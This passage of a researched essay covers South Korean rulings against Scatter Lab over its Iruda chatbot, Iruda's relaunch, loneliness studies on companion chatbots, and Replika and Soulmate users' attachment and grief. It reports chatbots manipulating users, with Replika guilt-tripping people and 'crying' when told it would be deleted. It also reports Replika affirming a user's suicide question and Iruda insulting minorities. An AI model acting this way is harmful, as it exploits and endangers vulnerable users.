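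Only the last two violations depended on Scatter Lab building an AI. Any careless app company could have committed the other six, but they still have some bearing on Iruda. For example, if Scatter Lab kept the chats of people who had closed their accounts, it may have trained Iruda on those chats too.

### Why logging in was not consent

Both apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the purposes for which Scatter Lab could use people's data. The company treated anyone who logged in as having agreed to the policy, and therefore to the use of their data for Iruda.

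The PIPC rejected this. It held that nobody could have foreseen from those words that their KakaoTalk messages would be used to develop and run a chatbot like Iruda. It also held that such use limited people's control over their own data and could harm them in ways they could not predict. According to Shin & Kim's case note on the decision, the commission also doubted that users had agreed to a new service in which other people might see their conversations.

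That detail leaves some doubt about how far the ruling goes. The phrase "new service development" may always be too vague to count as consent. Or it may cover a harmless new service, such as a better version of the app's own dating advice, but not one that sends people's messages to strangers. Shin & Kim warned companies only that consent may be invalid if its wording is too abstract or unclear for people to foresee how their data will be used.

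Companies understandably write such vague clauses because they often don't know what they will build with data when they collect it, and Shin & Kim point out that it is hard to ask everyone again later. But Scatter Lab could at least have asked the people who still opened its apps, using a single screen to explain that a chatbot would learn from their messages and might repeat them. Many would probably have refused, leaving the company with fewer messages to use.

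The reasoning about consent also leaves out the people users were chatting with. Every KakaoTalk conversation a user exported also contained messages from someone else, who might never have heard of Science of Love. Jo lists no violation that specifically concerns the other person in the chat. The figure of 600,000 counts the apps' users, so Scatter Lab probably held private messages from many more people.

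### The messages on GitHub

From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab shared AI models on GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages included 22 first names and 34 place names, and showed people's gender and whether the two people chatting were friends or lovers. Jo and Shin & Kim report that the place names identified districts and neighbourhoods. Future of Privacy Forum says in its English summary that these were left out, but this is probably a translation error, since Shin & Kim's account is in Korean.

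The difference matters because a first name alone identifies almost nobody in Seoul. Someone's classmates might recognise her from her first name, her neighbourhood and the fact that she is texting her boyfriend, though these details would still mean little to a stranger.

The PIPC applied Article 28-2(2) of PIPA, which bars anyone who gives pseudonymised information to a third party from including details that could be used to identify a particular person. The commission therefore treated these messages as pseudonymised, though badly, whereas it had found no attempt to pseudonymise the 9.4 billion messages used for training. The rule took effect with the amended act on 5 August 2020, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020). The messages had been online for about ten months by then, and Scatter Lab left them there for another five.

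These were 1,431 of 9.4 billion messages, about one in 6.6 million. They were the only ones anyone could download as a file, whereas Iruda's users saw its stored messages one at a time.

### Children under 14

PIPA requires a guardian's consent before a company collects data from a child under 14. According to Future of Privacy Forum, Scatter Lab had collected data from more than 200,000 such children through Text At, Science of Love and Iruda, because none of the three asked people to verify their age before signing up. The commission counted this as two violations, one for Text At and Science of Love and another for Iruda.

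The company broke this rule only because it lacked parental consent, so the PIPC did not have to decide whether a 12-year-old should be talking to a chatbot with the persona of a flirtatious 20-year-old.

### Was Iruda scientific research?

Some people sued Scatter Lab for damages over its use of their messages. The company argued that it had not needed their consent. Since August 2020, PIPA has allowed companies to process pseudonymised information without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. The act's definition of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. Two weeks after the PIPC's decision, Shin & Kim told clients that the law allowed them to pseudonymise data to develop a new service.

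To use the exception, Scatter Lab had to show both that it had pseudonymised the messages and that its purpose was research. The Seoul Eastern District Court rejected both arguments, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*. The summary doesn't give the court's reasons, but the weaknesses in both arguments are fairly clear. The PIPC had already found that the company left names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. And even if training a language model is research, it is hard to see how sending a woman's stored messages to hundreds of thousands of Facebook users could be, since the 100 million messages in the reply database were part of a finished product.

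Shin & Kim's case note makes the best argument for leniency. A company can delete the phone number column from a customer table, but in a chat someone may give her number in the middle of a sentence or spell it out in words. The firm considers it very difficult in practice to find and remove every such detail. Even a company that tries hard can miss some, and it has no clear way of knowing when it has done enough. The firm therefore suggests reading the law so that authorities punish companies for missed details only in cases of intent or gross negligence. That seems fair to a company that has made a serious attempt. It would not have helped Scatter Lab much, since the PIPC found that the company had not tried to remove such details from the training messages.

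### The damages

The court gave its judgment on 12 June 2025, more than four years after users of Science of Love began preparing a lawsuit. It found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent and ordered it to pay each successful plaintiff between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won. The company had appealed by mid-July (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). The appeal was still pending in April 2026, so the amounts may change.

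Neither Lee nor Hogan Lovells says how many plaintiffs won or why some received four times as much as others. The most likely reason is that some plaintiffs' messages were more sensitive. PIPA gives extra protection to sensitive information, including details of a person's sex life, and the PIPC had found that Scatter Lab processed such details without separate consent. A court could reasonably award more to someone whose intimate messages the company had used than to someone whose chats revealed only a name.

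These awards look very large beside the PIPC's penalty. Divided among the 600,000 people whose chats the company used, the penalty comes to

103,300,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 172 won each,

or about 15 US cents. The lowest award is about 580 times that, and the highest about 2,300 times.

The two sums have different purposes, however. The penalty punishes the company, and the money goes to the state. It consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million won. The version of PIPA then in force capped the surcharge for online services at 3 per cent of the revenue connected with the violation, so it depended on what the company earned rather than how many people it had wronged. Damages compensate only the individuals who sue, so anyone among the 600,000 people who did not join the lawsuit got nothing from either decision.

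The totals are still worth comparing, because a company deciding whether to ask for consent will consider how much it might have to pay altogether. The PIPC's penalty would cover the lowest court award for 1,033 people, or the highest for 258. If all 600,000 people had sued and won the lowest award, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, about 580 times the penalty. But most people will never go to court over $73, so a company can expect to pay far less. Together, the penalty and the risk of lawsuits were a weak deterrent, at least for a company of Scatter Lab's size in 2021.

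### What changed for other companies

The PIPC's first step after the decision was to publish a self-checklist for people who develop or operate AI services, *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표* (2021), on 31 May 2021. Companies use it voluntarily, and it separates what PIPA requires from what the commission only recommends. The checklist added no new duties, but it put the existing ones in one place for developers who might never have read the act.

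The commission went further in January 2025, in a case unrelated to chatbots. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent its customers' data to Alipay in Singapore without their consent. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored how likely each customer was to have enough money for their purchases in Apple's App Store. Kakao Pay sent data every day between June 2019 and May 2024, covering about 40 million people. The data included Android users, although the scores were for Apple's store. The PIPC (2025) imposed penalties of 5.97 billion won on Kakao Pay and about 2.4 billion won on Apple, which had not told users about Alipay's role. It also ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

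The penalty on Kakao Pay was nearly 60 times as large as Scatter Lab's, but it works out at about 149 won per person, slightly less than Scatter Lab's 172. An amount that small per customer is little deterrent. The order to Alipay was a different kind of sanction. A company that only pays a penalty can keep the model it built with other people's data, and may well gain more than it loses. The PIPC said it wanted to address the root of the violation, since Alipay had built the model on data that Kakao Pay had no right to send.

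Neither Jo nor Future of Privacy Forum mentions an order of this kind against Scatter Lab. The company had already volunteered to discard Iruda's database and model after the investigation. Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, adds that the company planned to delete the original chats from the two apps only for users who asked. It would therefore keep most of the chats it had used to build Iruda.

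South Korea has since relaxed the rule that Scatter Lab broke. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly amended PIPA to let companies develop AI with personal data they have not pseudonymised, even if they collected it for another purpose. The amendment takes effect on 9 March 2027. Kwon (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, gives examples of projects that need original recordings, including software that detects phone scams by voice and delivery robots that must recognise what pedestrians are doing. Until now, such projects could use the originals only under temporary exemptions.

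A company that wants to use the new exception must show three things, as Shin & Kim set out when the bill passed its committee in May 2026:

- Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make it difficult to develop the technology.
- The company has put the required safeguards in place.
- The project serves the public interest, benefits society or protects people's interests, and is very unlikely to harm the people in the data unfairly.

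The PIPC must then approve the project, and it can attach conditions. Shin & Kim call this effectively a permit system. The commission must also publish who applied and what for, check that companies keep to the terms, and stop the processing if a company obtained its approval dishonestly. Park (2026) reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* that on 23 November 2026 the commission proposed detailed rules that would require a company to name a responsible person and destroy the data once it no longer needs them.

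The first Iruda would probably not have qualified. The exception covers only data that a company collected lawfully, and the PIPC found that Text At and Science of Love had failed to get clear consent even for their own purposes. The exception is also for developing AI, which might include training a model but probably not sending people's stored messages to strangers. A company that had collected its chats lawfully could apply on the grounds that a companion chatbot relieves loneliness, that this benefits society, and that pseudonymised chats are too damaged to teach a program how friends talk. The PIPC would then have to decide whether such chatbots do people good, which it avoided doing in 2021.

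### Whom the rulings protected

Both decisions were mainly about the people whose messages Scatter Lab had used. The claim that Hogan Lovells summarises was about the use of 600,000 people's chats without their consent. Some of those people may also have talked to Iruda, but their claim did not depend on it. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action*, calls the winning plaintiffs chatbot users, which might wrongly suggest that they won damages for what happened when they talked to Iruda.

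One of the PIPC's eight findings protected some of the people who talked to Iruda. The PIPC found that the company had collected data through the chatbot from children under 14 without a guardian's consent. None of the findings dealt with Iruda's insults to minorities, its compliance with sexual abuse, or the affection some users felt for it.

The commission could hardly have done otherwise, since PIPA gives it power over personal data, not over how a chatbot treats people. In January 2021, civic groups had called for clear legal rules to control AI technology, so that ethical conduct would not depend on companies' goodwill, Asia Economy reported. The decisions changed nothing for the users who wrote to Scatter Lab that they missed Iruda. The company could have followed every PIPA rule on collecting, using and deleting data and still made Iruda as affectionate as it liked, let people rely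 on it for years and switched it off without notice. None of the eight findings would have applied in that case.

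## Iruda's return and the early evidence of benefit

Scatter Lab officially released a rebuilt Iruda on 27 October 2022, 21 months after withdrawing the first one. It ran on Nutty, the company's own messaging app, instead of Facebook Messenger. Nearly all the public information about the rebuild comes from Scatter Lab's executives, press statements and ethics documents. Oh criticised those documents at length but did not study the new chatbot. The PIPC had already contradicted the company about how carefully it cleaned the messages used for the first Iruda, so Scatter Lab's account of the second needs some caution.

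### What Scatter Lab changed

The biggest change was that Iruda now produced its replies with a generative model, Luda Gen1, instead of retrieving real women's messages. The company also blocked Iruda from sending sentences written by humans, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. The chief executive had told Chae in 2021 that if the database contained "I'm still doing this", Iruda might say "I'm working hard". This should have stopped strangers from receiving a woman's texts word for word, but some risk would remain because generative models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Scatter Lab said it had also pseudonymised that data.

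It is less clear how new the data was. The chief executive told Chae that the company had erased everything it collected for the first Iruda and was asking users of Science of Love for their consent again. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reported that the company had trained the new version on fresh data, without information about gender or age, to reduce bias. But under the deletion plan that Koo described, the company would have kept most of the original chats, so it could have reused some of them with renewed consent. That would be fair to the users who agreed, though the people they had been texting still had no say.

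Scatter Lab then trained the model further on examples of conversation it thought brought people closer. In one of the company's examples, a user says they are bad at singing, and Iruda answers that it doesn't matter because they only sing for fun. A new feature let Iruda respond to photos.

To address abusive and prejudiced talk, the company had three people check each piece of training data for discrimination. It also added a second model that looked for sexual content, aggression and bias in what users typed. When this model flagged a message, Iruda avoided the subject or gave a prewritten answer. For example, it would reply "Isn't that a prejudice?" to an attack on a minority. The company could also penalise users, so it no longer relied mainly on a list of forbidden words.

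Scatter Lab checked a random sample of replies and judged 99.56 per cent of them safe, against a target of 99 per cent. Lee doesn't say what counted as safe. Even by the company's figure, about one reply in 227 was unsafe, so someone who received 300 replies would get one or two unsafe ones on average. The company counted users who had more than 300 "conversations", presumably messages, on their first day, so that amount of chatting isn't unusual.

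Iruda's persona stayed much the same, and she was still a female student. Oh complains that Scatter Lab treated the scandal as an engineering problem. The company's ethics checklist of August 2022 dealt with sexual harassment in one vague sentence. Scatter Lab later added the male chatbot that its chief executive had mentioned in January 2021, a gentle 25-year-old art student named Kang Daon.

The government encouraged the checklist as a form of self-regulation. The science ministry's ethics forum reviewed a draft in June 2022, according to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*. The finished checklist follows the ten requirements of South Korea's national AI ethics guidelines, which include privacy, safety and respect for diversity. It also states that Scatter Lab creates all its AI to form "deep and intimate connections with people", so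 the company wanted users to become attached. Oh's account of the checklist does not mention how Scatter Lab would notice if someone came to rely on Iruda too much, or what it would do in response.

The company mainly published figures on how much people used the chatbot. In a three-week test before the launch, users of the new model talked to Iruda about 40 per cent more each week than users of the previous model and took 85 per cent more screenshots. The previous model was probably a trial version, because Iruda was already available on Nutty when the company's chief technology officer gave an interview in 2022, 요즘IT's *황성구 스캐터랩 CTO “관계의 가치를 기술로 구현하고 싶은 분들을 환영합니다”*. By late 2023 Iruda had 2 million users, who spent an average of 16 minutes a day with it. Like the length of XiaoIce's conversations, these figures show that people kept talking to the chatbot but not whether it did them any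 good.

### Four weeks with Iruda

For *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 234 students through Everytime, a platform popular at Korean universities. They excluded 19 who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm, 16 who missed an introductory meeting and 18 who did not complete a later survey. That leaves 181, although the paper analyses 176, half of them women. None had used Iruda before, and about half had never tried any social chatbot.

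The researchers asked the students to talk to Iruda at least three times a week for four weeks in September and October 2023. Some talked to it less often but stayed in the study. Those who finished received 50,000 won, about $40. Everyone answered the same questionnaires at the start, after two weeks and after four. The last column of the table shows the total change divided by the standard deviation at the start, which measures how widely the students' scores were spread.

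| Measure | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 27.97 | 26.78 | 26.39 | −0.14 |
| Social anxiety | 25.30 | 24.44 | 23.20 | −0.15 |
| Negative feelings | 23.62 | 20.85 | 21.18 | −0.33 |
| Positive feelings | 29.93 | 28.62 | 28.86 | −0.16 |
| Depression | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.66 | +0.04 |
| General anxiety | 3.23 | 3.07 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Stress | 17.19 | 16.48 | 17.09 | −0.02 |

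For loneliness, the calculation is

(27.97 − 26.39) / 11.07 ≈ 0.14.

The first four changes in the table were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, and the last three were not. But loneliness fell by only 1.58 points on a 20-item questionnaire, equivalent to each student moving one or two answers by a single step. The students had started about 6.5 points above the average an earlier study found for Korean university students, so they closed roughly a quarter of that gap.

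The study had no control group, so it can't show that Iruda caused even this small improvement. People often volunteer for a study about loneliness when they feel lonelier than usual, and many would feel better a month later anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. September is also the start of a Korean university semester, when students meet new classmates. The students knew what the researchers were interested in, and the analysis left out those who dropped out. Giving the same questionnaires to similar students who didn't use Iruda would have shown how much loneliness fell for such reasons. It might also have revealed a larger benefit, if loneliness among students normally rises during those weeks.

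The students' positive feelings fell about as much as their loneliness did. Anyone who attributes the drop in loneliness to Iruda should also attribute the drop in positive feelings to it. More likely, some of these changes had nothing to do with Iruda, but without a control group there is no way to tell which.

Kim and colleagues also looked for what predicted how lonely students would be at the end. After adjusting for loneliness at the start, students who reported more self-disclosure to Iruda were less lonely in week 4. This fits the idea that confiding in a chatbot helps, and the researchers suggest choosing topics that encourage self-disclosure. But they measured self-disclosure only once, at the end. Students who were already feeling better may have found it easier to open up, or those who liked Iruda may have given more positive answers to both sets of questions. The researchers also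 tried many possible predictors and kept the ones that fit best, which tends to make predictors look stronger than they are. The same analysis found that more resilient students ended up slightly lonelier, which is hard to explain.

To learn whether confiding in a chatbot helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to one that invites personal talk and others to one that doesn't. Confiding in a commercial chatbot also carries a privacy risk, because it gives the company more intimate messages, and Scatter Lab had already misused such messages once.

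In their written comments, 59 students mentioned the new Iruda's empathy, 51 called it a casual conversation partner, and 24 liked that it was always available. Fifty-four complained about its poor memory. (This is 31 per cent of the 176 participants, not over half as the paper states.) Thirteen disliked how often it messaged them, and 22 mentioned messages that made no sense coming from a program, such as a suggestion that they meet. Ten said that it flirted or treated them too much like a lover. Training on data without gender had evidently not made Iruda neutral, perhaps because its persona and its training in closeness had the opposite effect. Only 12 students described it as something like an intimate partner.

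### Experiments with a comparison group

The experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) did have comparison groups. The researchers, at Harvard Business School and two other universities, had interviewed the chief executive and investors of Replika, an American companion app, who said it made users less lonely. The paper first presents evidence that lonely people use such apps. About 5 per cent of 3,201 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, explicitly mentioned loneliness. So did 19.5 per cent of Replika's App Store reviews, compared with 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's.

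In April 2023 they recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person spent 15 minutes on one activity and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot, called Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3 with instructions to be creative and very talkative.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
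| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The researchers concluded that the chatbot reduced loneliness about as well as a person did. But that person was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend. With only about 50 people in each of these two groups, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between them.

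The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing a comprehension question, most of them because of a confusing item about the order of the survey. The results were similar when they included these people. Of those who talked to the chatbot posing as a human, only 37 per cent believed it was human, and the table leaves out the rest. The people in that row were therefore the most easily convinced, and may have differed from everyone else in other ways.

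A longer experiment, in April 2024, addresses some of the doubts about the Korean study. For a week, one group talked to a GPT-4 version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only rated their loneliness. In the chatbot group, 314 people completed all seven days, as did 362 in the control group. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chatbot session to 30.7 after it. The fall was largest on the first day and about equal on the other six, so the effect did not disappear as the novelty faded, at least within a week.

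But loneliness also fell in the control group, from 37.1 on day 2 to 33.1 on day 5. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions as a form of care. Over the same days, the chatbot group's ratings after each session fell by the same 4 points, from 32.9 to 28.9, so the chatbot group was about 4 points less lonely than the control group on both days. If each conversation had made people permanently less lonely, the gap should have widened. Most likely, people felt better just after talking to Jessie, and most of this effect had gone by the next day. In a study without a control group, like the Korean one, researchers could mistake a drop like the control group's for a benefit of the chatbot.

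More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23 per cent) than the control group (14 per cent). If those who disliked Jessie left, the results for the remaining group would look too favourable. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts or matched the two groups by demographic characteristics.

In May 2024 the researchers tested why the chatbot helped by giving each of 1,381 people one of three programs running on GPT-4. The caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that helped with any subject lowered it by 2.1. The third program, which handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, made no significant difference. Participants also rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot understood them and responded with attention and respect. The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited program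 12. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did.

The comparison between the three programs is strong evidence that a warm manner matters, because all three used the same underlying model. The evidence that feeling heard explains the effect is weaker, because people rated it in the same questionnaire as their loneliness after the chat. Someone who left in a good mood may have given favourable answers to everything.

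Asking people about loneliness before a chat might make them expect the chat to help, so in a last experiment, with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used the limited program. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for an immediate effect. A program that refuses to chat is a weak comparison, but the previous experiment suggests that using it did not make people lonelier.

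De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of using such apps for much longer is unknown. Their participants were also mostly ordinary American adults doing a paid task, not lonely people who had sought out a companion. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), discusses the result alongside a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The review notes that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.

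### What student users of Replika reported

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) studied people who had chosen a companion for themselves. In late 2021, the Stanford University researchers emailed randomly selected people from a list of Replika's users. They surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the app for more than a month and gave each a $20 gift card.

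On a standard questionnaire, 90 per cent of the students scored as lonely, and 43 per cent as severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90 per cent also reported medium or high social support. The researchers coded the students' written answers and found that 63 per cent described at least one benefit. Half of all the students used Replika as a friend or companion, 18 per cent described something like therapy, and 24 per cent said Replika had changed how they behaved or thought for the better.

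Thirty students, or 3 per cent, said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, and this finding drew the most attention. The survey had not asked about this directly, so others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. One student wrote that, at least once, Replika had "almost certainly" been the only reason they stayed alive. This account deserves to be taken seriously, but nobody can know what the student would have done without the app.

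The survey also addressed the fear that chatbots replace people. Among the other 976 students, 23 per cent said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with humans, and 8 per cent said that it had displaced them. The remaining 69 per cent reported neither effect, so this comparison covers less than a third of the group. Complaints were rare. One student felt dependent on Replika for their mental health, and two were uncomfortable with its sexual conversations.

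De Freitas and colleagues criticised the survey for selection bias, and Maples and colleagues warned about it themselves. The survey reached only people who were still on the user list after more than a month and were willing to spend 40 to 60 minutes on it. Anyone who had tried Replika, felt worse and deleted it within days could not take part, nor could anyone who had died by suicide. The 3 per cent is therefore a share of satisfied or at least persistent users, and doesn't estimate how often a companion saves a suicidal person's life.

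Replika also had safeguards that other companions might lack. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for it, and it referred users who mentioned suicide or abuse to crisis lines. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites the 3 per cent figure alongside a test of 29 commercially available chatbots, none of which gave an adequate response to a crisis.

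### What a reader could believe in 2024

At the end of 2024, the Korean study and the randomised trials lasting several weeks had not yet appeared. It was reasonable to believe that 15 minutes with a warm chatbot makes people feel somewhat less lonely immediately afterwards. This was an advance, because earlier reviews had found little evidence that other technologies, such as robot pets, reduced loneliness. It was also reasonable to think that companion chatbots had helped some users a great deal, perhaps including a few at risk of suicide.

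The evidence that companion chatbots make people less lonely over months was much weaker. De Freitas and colleagues had followed people for only a week and found no sign that the benefit built up. The evidence also did not show that attachment to a chatbot was safe, because the experiments did not measure dependence and the survey had mostly missed the people who would have had reason to complain.

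## Romantic bonds with Replika and ChatGPT, and what happened when they were changed

To learn how people go from trying a chatbot to loving it, researchers have mostly interviewed users or read their forum posts. The experiments with Jessie and the survey of students who used Replika could not track that change.

### How the bonds form

For *My chatbot companion* (2021), Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had become friends with Replika and drew on social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by gradually telling each other more private things. The relationships usually began with curiosity and superficial chat. As users came to trust Replika, they disclosed more and explored their feelings with it, until the bond became stable. Replika imitated the mutual disclosure between humans by telling users about its own supposed hopes and worries.

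All 18 had become friends with the chatbot, so the study describes how the friendship develops but not how many people quit before it does. Xie and Pentina, who interviewed 14 Replika users, put more weight on need. In their account, people become attached when they are distressed and lack human company, and when the chatbot's replies seem to offer support and security.

In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) examined how such bonds could do harm. They searched the r/Replika forum on Reddit for words connected with mental health, such as "lonely" and "panic attack", and kept 582 posts written by 500 users between June 2017 and April 2021. Bad experiences appeared in 218 posts and good ones in 144. The search terms favoured people who were struggling, so this ratio is weak evidence about Replika's users in general.

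Emotional dependence stood out as a pattern. Laestadius and colleagues argue that it differs from compulsive phone use because users also looked after what they took to be Replika's needs. Replika often told people that it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty for neglecting it and pictured "her" sitting by the phone. Another told Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". That user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

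Most of the lonely users said they had been lonely before they found Replika, and some thought it had improved their social skills. Replika was most dangerous for people who had nobody else. When one user asked whether it would be good if they killed themselves, it replied "it would, yes". Some people found such replies funny, but one user who was close to self-harm wrote that they had needed Replika to help and it was making things worse.

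Replika's users had chosen an app sold as a companion. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but it is the most common AI partner on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 27,000 members who have or discuss AI partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Software grouped the posts by similarity, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then classified each one on 19 questions, such as how the relationship had begun. The partner was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7 per cent of posts and Replika in 1.6 per cent, although Replika's users have their own forums.

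In 10.2 per cent of the posts (about 154), the writer had not been looking for a companion, and in 6.5 per cent (about 98), the writer had. In the rest, the writer didn't say. Most of the unsought bonds grew out of practical tasks. One member opened an account out of curiosity, then started adding emoji and endearments, and eventually gave the chatbot a name.

The true share of unsought bonds may be lower. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that newcomers follow a script when they introduce themselves, stressing that they never went looking for an AI partner and sometimes adding that they are not lonely. People who expect ridicule have a reason to describe it that way. When the researchers repeated the sorting with a second language model, its results agreed only moderately with the first model's. Still, even a much lower share would mean that a company can acquire attached users without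 marketing a companion. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviews with 30, also describes companionship emerging alongside productive use.

Forums can also make romance look more common than it is. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used several language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight companion forums. The search favoured words about relationships, but only 45 per cent of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot. Of the 970 posts that focused on the relationship itself, about 46 per cent were about romance, or about 8 per cent of all the posts.

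People who do bond with a chatbot can form a very strong attachment. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 people from Replika forums. On average, they rated Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they were probably more withdrawn than most people.

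### Replika removes erotic role-play

Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with it, and subscribers could also engage in erotic role-play. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's operator, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites press tests and app-store reviews reporting sexually inappropriate replies. New users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender, and Replika did not block people who said they were under age. The Garante added that an app designed to influence people's moods could increase the risks to vulnerable users. The order went further than South Korea's PIPC, whose findings against Scatter Lab dealt only with data.

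Luka removed erotic role-play worldwide at about the same time, without warning, although the order covered only Italy and did not require the removal. Replika now responded to sexual advances with "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or how long the change would last.

De Freitas and colleagues gathered 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and compared those from before 3 February with the rest. Average daily posts rose from 93 to 374, with negative posts rising from 23 to 141 and positive ones from 24 to 60. The shift towards negative posts was larger than in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later update, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain it.

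The evidence of damage to mental health is thinner. Posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts. The forum's moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide hotlines. But posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Many of the people complaining were therefore doing so at least partly as customers who had lost something they had paid for.

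### Had the companion become someone else?

De Freitas and colleagues proposed that users mourned because they felt the original companion was gone. Earlier research had found that people judge whether someone is still the same person by morals and personality more than by memory. A relative with dementia may therefore seem like the same person after forgetting names but like a different person after turning cruel.

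Some forum posts fit this idea. The researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika, including 40 that described losing it altogether. To test cause and effect, they ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each person imagined an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them. Half also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

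| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

People who imagined a cold companion also agreed more strongly that it was no longer the same one, and in the researchers' statistical model this belief accounted for most of the extra mourning. But participants answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page, and about an event that had not happened. The experiment is good evidence that coldness would upset users and that a way to change the companion back would help, but weaker evidence that the changed identity is the reason they would be upset.

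Even improvements to a companion can upset users. In another experiment, with 302 users, expected mourning averaged 14 points when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could also talk to 8,000 other people at once and be in love with 600 of them.

### The Italian case after 2023

On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the change, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, including its erotic role-play. New users could not use that version. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka also promised Italian users a paid version with romantic but not sexual content. The Garante suspended its block on 22 June 2023, on conditions that included an age check on every sign-up page and an easy way for users to obtain or delete their data.

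In the April 2025 decision, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that, as of 2 February 2023, the company had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. The fine did not concern how Luka had treated the adults who were attached to Replika. On 19 May 2025, the Garante said that the newer age checks were still deficient and that it had opened an inquiry into how Luka trained its model. An appeal against the decision is pending.

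### The closure of Soulmate

Some Replika users moved to a rival app called Soulmate, which shut down later in 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of its users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. One of them, Mike, says in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* that he felt he was losing the love of his life. Others were only disappointed, according to the university's information school.

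These users knew the closure was coming, so they could prepare for it, often together with the chatbot. Most saved their companion's persona and tried to recreate it on another platform. Futurism describes a user who asked her companion, Allur, whether she should do this. It told her not to, and she held her own mourning ritual the day before the closure. Another user asked his companion questions and used its answers to build an imitation in a different app.

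Banks warns that if other people don't recognise the loss of a companion chatbot as real, users may grieve deeply without support. Her sample was small, and people who felt little about the shutdown had less reason to answer. Her study shows how attached users can experience a shutdown, but not how common severe grief is.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

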